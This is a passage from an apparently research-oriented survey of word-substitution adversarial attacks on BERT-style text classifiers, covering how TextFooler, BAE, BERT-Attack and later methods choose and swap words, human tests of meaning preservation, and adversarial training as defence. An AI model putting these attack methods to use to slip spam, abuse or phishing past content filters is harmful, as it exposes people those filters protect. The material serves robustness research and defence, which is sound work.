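To rank the words, the attack deletes each in turn and asks the classifier about the shortened text. Write p_y(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to label y for text x, and x∖w for the text without the word w. If the classifier still answers y, the importance of w is the fall in probability:

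I(w) = p_y(x) − p_y(x∖w).

If the deletion changes the answer to another label z, the rise in the probability of z counts as well:

I(w) = [p_y(x) − p_y(x∖w)] + [p_z(x∖w) − p_z(x)].

With only two categories, the two brackets are equal, so a word whose deletion flips the answer gets double credit.

TextFooler skips very common words such as "the". For each remaining word, starting with the most important, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word embeddings, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. It uses counter-fitted embeddings to keep out opposites. Roth and colleagues explain that these embeddings have been further processed to move synonyms closer together and merely related words further apart.

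Two filters then shorten the list. The first removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word. The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a whole sentence into an embedding. It removes the candidate if the similarity is below a threshold.

The attack tries the surviving candidates on the classifier. If any change the prediction, the attack picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

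In this example, a classifier correctly labels the one-line review "A dull plot and a wooden cast" as negative. The probabilities and candidate lists are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | |
| dull | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| wooden | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| plot | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| cast | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The attack starts with "dull". Suppose its neighbours are "boring", "tedious", "drab", "blunt" and "dullness". The part-of-speech filter removes "dullness", and the sentence encoder removes "blunt", which is a synonym of "dull" only when describing knives. The probability of "negative" is 0.95 with "boring", 0.91 with "tedious" and 0.62 with "drab". None of these changes the predicted label, so the attack keeps "drab", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "wooden".

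Here the candidates are "timber", "woody" and "stiff". The attack discards "timber" because it is a noun. "Woody" lowers the probability to 0.31 and "stiff" to 0.44, so either one changes the classification. The attack chooses "stiff" if the encoder scores that sentence as closer to the original, even though "woody" had the larger effect. The classifier then labels "A drab plot and a stiff cast" as positive. The attack has used 13 queries: one for the original, one for deleting each of the seven words, and five for the candidates.

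"Woody" was on the list because each word has a single embedding for all its senses. The attack then relies on the sentence encoder to reject "woody" as a description of actors. When Jin and colleagues removed the encoder's check, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the altered texts were also less similar to the originals.

### What the attack did to BERT

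BERT was then the leading text classifier. Jin and colleagues attacked versions of it trained for five tasks, using up to 1,000 test texts for each.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
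| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

These percentages amount to three or four changed words in a short film review and nine or ten in a news item. Older models did worse. An LSTM's accuracy on the long film reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3% when the attack changed 5.1% of the words. On the same task, the genetic attack had changed nearly three times as many words and succeeded slightly less often.

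The ranking accounts for much of this. When the attack chose words at random but changed the same number of them, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short film reviews and 80.8% of the news items correctly. The classifier's decision depends mostly on a few words, so an attacker who can find them needs few changes.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake news classifier call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real. Someone spreading false stories needs the second kind of error, so the result is less alarming than it looks from a single accuracy figure, which combines both kinds.

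The altered texts also mostly failed to fool other models. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the long film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, another older type of classifier, and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. An attacker therefore does much better with access to the target model, and that access must allow hundreds of queries that return probabilities.

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 short film reviews altered to fool the LSTM and 100 sentence pairs altered to fool BERT. For each pair, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Human labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. On a grammar scale up to 5, the altered reviews scored 4.01 and the originals 4.22. The judges also rated each altered text as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar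 (0), and the reviews averaged 0.91.

If these figures held for BERT too, the attack would be about as damaging as it seemed. For example, if 8% of the successful attacks on short reviews had really changed the sentiment, excluding them would raise BERT's after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to about 17.5%. But the judges saw none of the news items, where the attack changed the largest share of words, and people in later tests found that many of TextFooler's edits do change the meaning.

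The automatic similarity score can't settle whether the edits preserve meaning. Across the classification tasks, the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in the score. Jin and colleagues count this in the score's favour, but it also means that the score added little information beyond a count of the changed words.

The researchers noticed some of the faults themselves. In the sentence-pair task, TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". It also replaced "kid" with "girl", which matters when the question is whether "a girl is running" follows from a sentence about a kid. Jin and colleagues present another edit, from "melrose place" to "melrose spot", as a success for the sentence encoder, but *Melrose Place* is a television series, and the edited text no longer refers to it.

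### Letting a language model propose the words

BERT was trained to predict missing words, and in 2020 two groups used it to find replacements that fit the whole sentence. A word embedding gives "broke" as a synonym for "poor" whether "poor" describes a beggar or the service in a restaurant. A language model given "The restaurant service was" is more likely to produce "terrible".

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word in a sentence and takes BERT's 50 likeliest guesses as candidate replacements. A guess can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well propose "bad" in place of "good". The attack relies on a sentence encoder and a part-of-speech check to remove unsuitable candidates. It can also insert new words next to existing ones.

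*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in place while BERT predicts substitutes. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", the remaining words would not favour "cat" over "dog". Leaving the word visible keeps the substitutes closer to its meaning and lets BERT generate them for the whole text in one pass. For sentiment tasks, the attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

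BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1%, about the same as TextFooler's 6.6%. But it changed 4.1% of the words instead of 12.8%, and used 273 queries instead of 743. On IMDb reviews, it took 16 seconds per text, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack.

Changing less of a text did not always preserve its meaning. For IMDb reviews, people identified the correct label for 91% of the originals and 85% of the altered texts. In a sentence-pair task, the figures were 90% and 70%. Li and colleagues suggest that the second task is harder for people because the two sentences originally share many words, and the attack removes some of that overlap. But in their own example, the attack seems simply to have changed the meaning, by replacing "Some rooms have balconies" with "Many rooms have balconies". They acknowledge that the model sometimes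 proposes antonyms or unrelated words.

In Garg and Ramakrishnan's human tests, readers recognised the original sentiment in 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts, depending on the dataset, and 84% or 85% of texts in which BAE had only replaced words, compared with 90% to 96% of unaltered texts. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". When BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, the sentence encoder rated the results as more similar to the originals, but readers found them less natural and recognised the sentiment less often. This is a reason not to rely on the encoder, which the attacks use to check whether an edit preserves meaning.

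### Using the attacks for defence

Jin said in the MIT News article *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* that tools such as spam filters and hate speech detectors need defences, and that building them requires examining the attacks first. The TextFooler paper includes a small test of this idea. The researchers ran TextFooler on the training texts, added the adversarial examples that fooled BERT to the original training data, retrained BERT from scratch and attacked it again. On short film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%.

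This was a real gain, measured with a fresh attack, but an attacker would still succeed on most reviews. Li and colleagues got a better result on the sentence-pair task. Retraining BERT on the output of BERT-Attack raised its after-attack accuracy from 7.9% to 23.1% and lowered its clean accuracy by only half a point, from 85.1% to 84.6%. In each experiment, however, the same attack supplied the training examples and tested the classifier, so the classifier may have learned to resist only that attack.

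Running many attacks on the same classifier was difficult while each research group used its own code, models and test samples. Garg and Ramakrishnan, for example, reported that TextFooler left BERT with 30.7% accuracy on short film reviews, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 11.5%. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that made such comparisons routine. The library builds each attack from the goal function and constraints described earlier, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that chooses among them. TextFooler and BAE share a search method and differ mainly in where they get their candidate words. The first release included 16 published attacks and 82 trained models, and users could run any of the attacks with a single command.

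When Morris and colleagues reran the older attacks, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 88.7% of short film reviews, close to the original 86.7%. The genetic attack succeeded against an LSTM on 73.0% of long film reviews, down from the original 97%. Morris and colleagues had expected a drop because their version checked more strictly whether each new word suited its context. An attack's apparent strength can therefore depend largely on how much its constraints allow it to damage the text.

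The library can also train a classifier on any of its attacks. Morris and colleagues tried this with an LSTM and 3,000 sentences from film reviews. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in per cent.

| Training | No attack | TextFooler | BAE | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | Pruthi's misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 2.2 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 59.0 |
| On TextFooler's examples | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 52.6 |

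The classifier also gained some protection against other attacks, including one that uses misspellings, but it lost 15 points of clean accuracy on a task where guessing gives about 50%. By the break-even formula given earlier, this training reduces total errors only if more than 36% of all texts come from attackers using TextFooler. The loss was probably larger because the training replaced the original sentences with their altered versions, whereas Jin and colleagues had kept both.

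### Why training on text attacks is expensive

Adversarial training works best when the examples exploit the classifier's current weaknesses, so developers have to keep generating new examples as it learns. For images this takes fairly little computation, because a few passes through the model are enough to work out how to adjust every pixel at once. Text takes more, because the attacker has to search among whole words.

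TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDb review. Attacking 20,000 training reviews once would therefore take more than 22 million passes through BERT, while an ordinary round of training takes 20,000, each followed by a backward pass. Each round also changes the classifier, so the old examples may no longer fool it. According to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021), the sentence encoder can take up to 9 gigabytes of GPU memory, leaving less for training BERT.

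Their method, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), reduces the cost in several ways. Developers have full access to their own classifier, so they can use its gradients. Instead of deleting every word in turn, A2T computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding e and adds up the absolute values of its components:

I(w) = ‖∂ loss / ∂e‖₁.

A2T ranks all the words in a text with one forward and one backward pass. It also looks up each word's neighbours in a precomputed list, and checks sentences with an encoder that needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDb reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Changing the ranking method alone cut TextFooler's time to 8,760 seconds.

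Yoo and Qi further reduced computation by generating adversarial examples for only a fifth of the training set. They trained BERT for one round on the original texts, then for three rounds on those texts plus adversarial examples, which they generated anew before each round. On IMDb reviews, generating examples for a larger share of the training set did not make the classifier more robust.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training, in per cent.

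| Attack | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 |

Clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on the long film reviews and by smaller amounts on the other two datasets, which makes A2T worth using even where attacks are rare. Its protection against other attacks is much less impressive. It was substantial on long reviews, but TextFooler succeeded almost as often as before on short ones and slightly more often on Yelp reviews.

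One likely reason is that A2T has stricter constraints than TextFooler, so the classifier never trained on the looser swaps that TextFooler allows. Some of those swaps may change the meaning, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Part of the gain on long reviews also doesn't depend on training against attacks. When Yoo and Qi instead added reviews machine-translated into German and back, A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%.

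Their results also show that testing a retrained classifier on old adversarial examples is misleading. They collected 1,000 long reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and the retrained BERT classified 94.0% of them correctly. Yet when TextFooler attacked the retrained model directly, it succeeded on 66.0% of the reviews. For short reviews, the retrained model classified 57.6% of the old examples correctly, and the direct attack succeeded on 90.6%.

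Yoo and Qi also trained BERT with a version of A2T in which a language model proposed the replacement words. The trained classifier resisted BAE better on short reviews and Yelp reviews, but its clean accuracy fell on every dataset. They suspect that the language model often suggested words that changed the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" and the review keeps its favourable label, the classifier learns to associate "bad" with favourable reviews. An attack used for training must therefore preserve meaning more strictly than one used only to find weaknesses.

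### Synonym search since then

TextFooler and BAE are still used for comparison, and *destroR* (2025), which tests Bengali classifiers, calls them standard baselines. Researchers have mostly worked on reducing the number of queries or the amount of information the search needs, which brings it closer to what a real attacker can do.

Ranking words by deletion requires one query per word before the attack changes anything, which is 885 queries for an average article in the fake news test. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tests other ways of selecting words that are meant to reduce the number of queries, especially for long texts. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses a group of stand-in models to prepare several altered versions of a text, then tries them on the target and counts the attack as a success if any of them works.

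Other attacks, such as *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), use only the label the classifier chooses, not its probabilities. LBA swaps words at random until the label changes, then looks for a version that still fools the classifier but reads better and stays closer to the original. Guo and colleagues argue that greedy attacks miss good solutions because each change is final. In the invented example above, TextFooler doesn't check whether it still needs "drab" after it finds "stiff". LBA revisits earlier choices and learns which word positions tend to change the label. Guo and colleagues tested it on six models, from BERT to OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), and report that it outperformed earlier attacks of its type.

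*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) presented GAversary, an attack that uses evolutionary search to choose sets of word replacements, much as the genetic attack of 2018 did. It differs mainly in how it finds candidate words. It hides a word, uses up to four words on each side to estimate an embedding that would fit the gap, and takes the words with the nearest embeddings. On short film reviews, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, compared with 36.5% for BAE and 59.8% for A2T. On news topics, it reduced BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%.

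It is unclear how much of GAversary's advantage comes from better search. It changed 20.7% of the words in the film reviews, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T, and used about 133 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T. It also places no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning, whereas BAE and A2T constrain both. An attack with more freedom would probably succeed more often even with the same search. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for testing classifiers when finding weaknesses matters more than keeping the text intact.

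Examples include "Congress Passes Bill" changed to "Senate Passes Bill" and, in several texts, "the" replaced with "per". All three attacks replaced names. "Melbourne", for example, became other Australian cities, which have similar embeddings. A story about Sydney has the same news topic as one about Melbourne, so the correct label stays the same and the classifier has still made a mistake, but the edit has changed the facts.

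## Human tests of whether the attacks preserve meaning

An altered text counts as a success for TextFooler and similar attacks if it fools the classifier and its similarity score is above a threshold. Few people read the altered texts in the early evaluations. Jin and colleagues used two judges for TextFooler, and according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, BAE and BERT-Attack had three each. From 2020, several groups showed altered texts to more readers, who often disagreed with the similarity scores.

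### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had produced favourable results because of how the question was worded. Researchers had usually asked how "similar" two texts were, and two long reviews that differ in three words are similar even if one of those words reverses the verdict. Morris and colleagues instead showed people each pair of texts side by side with the changes highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that an attack's average score should be at least 4 ("agree").

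The readers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten of them rated each of 100 randomly chosen adversarial examples. TextFooler's edits, made against BERT, averaged 3.28, meaning that readers were on the whole unsure whether the edits had kept the meaning. The genetic attack's edits, made against an LSTM, averaged 2.70, meaning that readers leaned towards thinking the edits had not kept it.

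Some of the edits clearly change the meaning. One review praised three film-makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler turned into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable given the new wording. Other cases are less clear, and the readers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten readers chose the most popular of the five answers, so the averages are more reliable than the verdict on any single text.

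The attacks also damaged the grammar. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". When readers had to say whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged altered reviews in 570 of 1,000 judgements and genuine ones in 186 of 1,000, so altered reviews passed as real 43% of the time.

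### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues then tested how well TextFooler would do if its edits had to satisfy human readers. They kept its search method and changed its filters. To set the word threshold, they asked people whether a given word swap generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a cosine similarity of 0.90. They give TextFooler's original threshold as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7. With the word threshold fixed, they generated texts at several sentence thresholds and asked people whether the meaning was preserved. The average answer reached "agree" at a threshold of 0.98. Finally, they used LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced an error it could detect.

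The table compares the original attack with the strict one, both against BERT.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original → strict | Attack success (%), original → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0 → 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2 → 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6 → 10.6 |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it and keeping the other two filters brought success on Yelp reviews back up to 74.6%. Removing only the sentence threshold gave 22.9%, and removing only the grammar checker gave 5.8%. Most of TextFooler's original successes therefore depended on replacement words that people would not accept as equivalent.

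The same method settled an older comparison between TextFooler and the genetic attack. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for its own attack, but the two attacks differed in both their search and their filters. With TextFooler's filters on both, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With the strict filters, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's search was no better at finding adversarial examples, but under the strict filters it needed only 27 queries per text, while the genetic search needed more than 4,400.

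Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That is fair if the conclusion is limited to current attacks. The strict figures cover only what two searches found within a small set of very safe swaps, and the thresholds also exclude many good swaps, as Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. The share of reviews for which some faithful rewording would fool BERT is probably higher than 10.6%. Even a 10.6% success rate would be useful to a spammer, who can try ten messages and see which one gets through.

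### How many successful attacks are valid

Hauser and colleagues agree with the general conclusion. They studied four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. They asked readers about one swap at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues had asked about whole texts. Readers saw the changed word with a few words of context and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. The researchers called a swap valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"), and 24% of TextFooler's swaps met that standard.

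An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if all of them are. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, they estimate

share of valid attacks = p(1) q + p(2) q² + p(3) q³ + …

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 0.24², or 5.8%, for two words and to 0.24⁴, or about 0.3%, for four. Averaging over the number of words the attacks actually changed gives about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. These averages are the basis for their headline claim that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

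Nearly all of TextFooler's 4% must come from very short edits. When the researchers ran TextFooler on Yelp training reviews, 26% of the adversarial examples differed from the original by one or two words. If half of those changed one word and half changed two, they would contribute 0.13 × 24% + 0.13 × 5.8%, or 3.9 of the 4 percentage points.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each swap in a text is valid independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false but argue that it favours the attacks by overestimating the chance that all the swaps are valid. Attacks other than PWWS choose the final swap for its similarity, so the earlier swaps must be worse than average, and for a given average, the product is smaller when the probabilities within a text are unequal. Readers are also less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone.

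Both points are sound, but differences between texts push the other way. Suppose that a fifth of texts consist of words with plenty of good synonyms, so that each swap there is valid with a probability of 80%, and that in the remaining texts the probability is 10%. The average is still 24%. The chance that four swaps are all valid is now

0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 8%,

which is about 25 times the 0.3% that independence gives. These numbers are invented, but texts surely do differ in this way, and ratings of isolated swaps can't show by how much. In the extreme case, where a text's swaps are either all valid or all invalid, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The 24% is itself an estimate from 100 swaps and could easily be off by eight points. Most of TextFooler's successes would still contain a swap that readers reject, so the conclusion survives, but "96%" is much less certain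 than it looks. For BAE, where only 3% of swaps passed, the assumption hardly matters.

Human ratings also need checking. In a first trial, many of the paid workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they had judged whether both words fitted the sentence. The researchers added a warning to the instructions and mixed in test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" so they could reject workers who gave strange answers.

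### Why the filters miss bad swaps

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the source of the bad swaps. They began with PWWS, which should be the safest method because it uses a dictionary, WordNet. In WordNet, "recommend" has one sense close to "commend" and another close to "urge". Only the first fits a film review that says "I highly recommend it", but PWWS puts the synonyms for all senses into one list. Of 26,600 words PWWS replaced in news items, 20.2% were replaced with a synonym for the right sense, 75.4% with a synonym for a wrong sense and 3.8% with another form of the same word.

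Lists drawn from embeddings or from BERT contained even fewer synonyms. The counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses gave an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense among 30 candidates for a word, and BERT gave 0.08 when it filled in a blank. Between 27 and 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the word.

These counts understate how many candidates a reader would accept. WordNet omits many acceptable replacements, a program decided which sense each word had, and nobody rated the unlisted candidates. Hauser and colleagues' readers accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, which is a better guide to the quality of the final output. But nearly all the candidates on the lists are doubtful, which shows how much the attacks rely on their filters.

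The filters miss errors they are meant to catch. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity separates synonyms from opposites and random words quite well. However, it hardly distinguishes a synonym for the right sense from one for the wrong sense, and it rates other forms of the same word as closer than true synonyms. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours swaps such as "compare" to "compares". LanguageTool should reject these swaps when they break the grammar, but when Chiang and Lee deliberately corrupted an average of 4.4 verbs per sentence, it reported fewer than one error on average. The strict TextFooler's perfect grammar score is thus partly due to errors that LanguageTool missed, and Chiang and Lee report that the attack's output often contains ungrammatical verb forms. A reader would still understand them, so this weakens the claim about grammar more than the one about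 meaning.

Sentence encoders have a different fault, which is that they give two sentences a high similarity score whenever most of the words are the same. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items with opposites, and the score fell about as slowly as it did with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum similarity around 0.85 or lower.

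When such a filter errs, an attack can attribute the error to the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) describes a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side, and the second is changed from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly switches from "follows" to "contradicts", but the encoder gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack would record a classifier error. Morris is more optimistic about encoders than Chiang and Lee. He searched for swaps to opposites that would pass the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and at any given threshold found them less than half as often as ordinary adversarial examples. But the two searches had different rules, and comparing them provides little evidence of how many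 ordinary examples kept their meaning.

TextFooler's sentence filter was also nearly useless as implemented. According to Hauser and colleagues, the program compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing with the original, at the same thresholds, cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 25.0% on news items and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

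### When the meaning changes but the label does not

An edited text can lose part of its meaning and still keep its label. Hauser and colleagues tested only whether the meaning survived, while Dyrmishi and colleagues tested both meaning and label. The 378 participants in the second study read review texts of at most 50 words, drawn from three collections and altered by nine attacks to fool DistilBERT. They classified each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

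The table sets the results for four of the attacks beside the share of single swaps that Hauser and colleagues' readers accepted.

| Attack | Swaps accepted (%) | Meaning kept (1–4) | Label kept (%) | Suspected of alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24 | 2.47 | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| PWWS | 13 | 2.09 | 74.8 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 7 | 2.07 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| BAE | 3 | 1.70 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
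| Unaltered texts | | | 88.8 | 21.4 |

Two groups of readers ranked the attacks in the same order, even though they answered different questions about partly different texts. This is good evidence that the differences between the attacks are real. Of the four attacks, BAE produced the least suspicious texts, but they kept their label only slightly more often than chance. This is consistent with BAE's tendency to choose words that suit the sentence but may reverse its meaning. However, Garg and Ramakrishnan's own judges had recognised the sentiment far more often.

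Across all nine attacks, participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label. They also disagreed with the label of 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks do not account for all of the other 28.1%. The sample gave equal weight to light and heavy edits, with up to 40% of the words changed, and the attacks would probably produce a different mixture without this balancing.

Readers rated TextFooler's preservation of meaning between "somehow" and "almost", yet they recognised the sentiment of its altered reviews nearly as often as that of unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes an example that shows how both findings can be true. A reviewer marvels that big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies"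 ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", a plainly wrong substitute. Readers of the full review still gave it the most negative rating available, because the rest of it left no doubt, but the classifier mistakenly called it positive.

Sentiment classifiers based on BERT and its relatives seldom fail on careful synonym swaps, at least those that current searches find, but they often fail on clumsy swaps that don't mislead a human reader. Calling them robust therefore goes too far. How much their weakness to clumsy swaps matters depends on the task. It is a real defect in software that counts favourable reviews, but it is of little use to someone spreading a particular false story, because the edited text must keep the story's details.

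Mozes and colleagues also tested whether people could make better swaps than the programs. They recruited 43 workers to attack RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on long film reviews. After practising, each worker altered four reviews one word at a time, with instructions to preserve meaning and grammar. The interface coloured the influential words and showed the classifier's answer after every change.

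The workers fooled RoBERTa on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice round in which they could ignore meaning. Other people judged that only 58% of the workers' successful texts had kept their sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, which had fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of the reviews. These sentiment figures exclude texts that readers rated as exactly neutral, so they probably overstate how well all the attackers preserved sentiment. The workers needed an average of 10.9 queries for each successful text that kept its sentiment, and TextFooler needed 515, but the query count omits the help the workers got from the coloured words.

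The result suggests that poor thresholds are only part of the problem, since people who understand the words also struggle to change a classifier's output one word at a time without changing the review's meaning. It doesn't establish that good swaps are very rare, because a person can't be asked to try thousands. Mozes and colleagues suggest that attacks may have to rewrite phrases instead of single words.

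### Do readers have to be fooled?

Chen and colleagues instead argue that much of this testing measures the wrong thing, because security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone who posts abuse wants the target to feel abused and doesn't care whether the post looks edited. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier questioned whether attackers need their changes to be undetectable. On this view, it hardly matters that readers suspected 60% of the altered texts in the survey, or that LanguageTool found new errors in half of TextFooler's.

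Dyrmishi and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They argue that fake news, phishing and hate speech are aimed at people, so a text that gets past the filter must still have its intended effect on the reader. They cite an altered news item that refers to a "Donald Hobo", which will mislead nobody. Readers may likewise recognise a phishing email by its strange English.

Each side is right about its own examples. Phishing emails and fake reviews depend on trust, so they need to be fluent. Insults, threats and advertisements for pills don't depend on trust, so fluency is usually the wrong test for them. In either case, the attack must still preserve meaning. Chen and colleagues' own annotators found that abuse survived much better in the team's crude attack, which used the tricks of ordinary users, than in TextFooler's output. The team's argument therefore supports misspellings more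 than synonym attacks.

Researchers still use automatic scores despite these criticisms. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes its tasks from Chen and colleagues' collection, including spam, disinformation and toxic comments. It evaluates the altered texts by their Universal Sentence Encoder similarity score, how predictable they are to a language model, and the increase in grammatical errors. The similarity score rates opposites almost as highly as synonyms, and the other two measure fluency, which Chen and colleagues think many attackers don't need.

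### Training on unrealistic examples

An edit that would never deceive a reader might still be useful for training. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts easily noticed errors only if the purpose is to make the model more robust. Such examples are also quick to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) needed 0.15 seconds to produce one with DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and 0.7 seconds with TextFooler.

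Morris and colleagues tested whether training on examples from synonym attacks makes a classifier more robust. From 9,595 short film reviews, the original TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version produced 825. The researchers added each set to the original training data, trained BERT five times on each combination from different random starting points, and ran both attacks on the trained models. Neither set made a significant difference to robustness. The original TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and the strict version's examples slightly raised it.

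This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who reported a gain from retraining BERT on the same kind of reviews. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs that varied only in their random start, and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and happened to get a good one. That explanation is a guess, but the variation between runs is a reason to distrust any small gain measured on a single model.

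Dyrmishi and colleagues got clearer gains with a different training method. They trained DistilBERT for one round on ordinary texts and then for four rounds on adversarial examples, with one new example per text in each round. They then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Texts | Trained on | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Ordinary texts | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
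| | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
| | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Tweets, offensive or not | Ordinary texts | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| News topics | Ordinary texts | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

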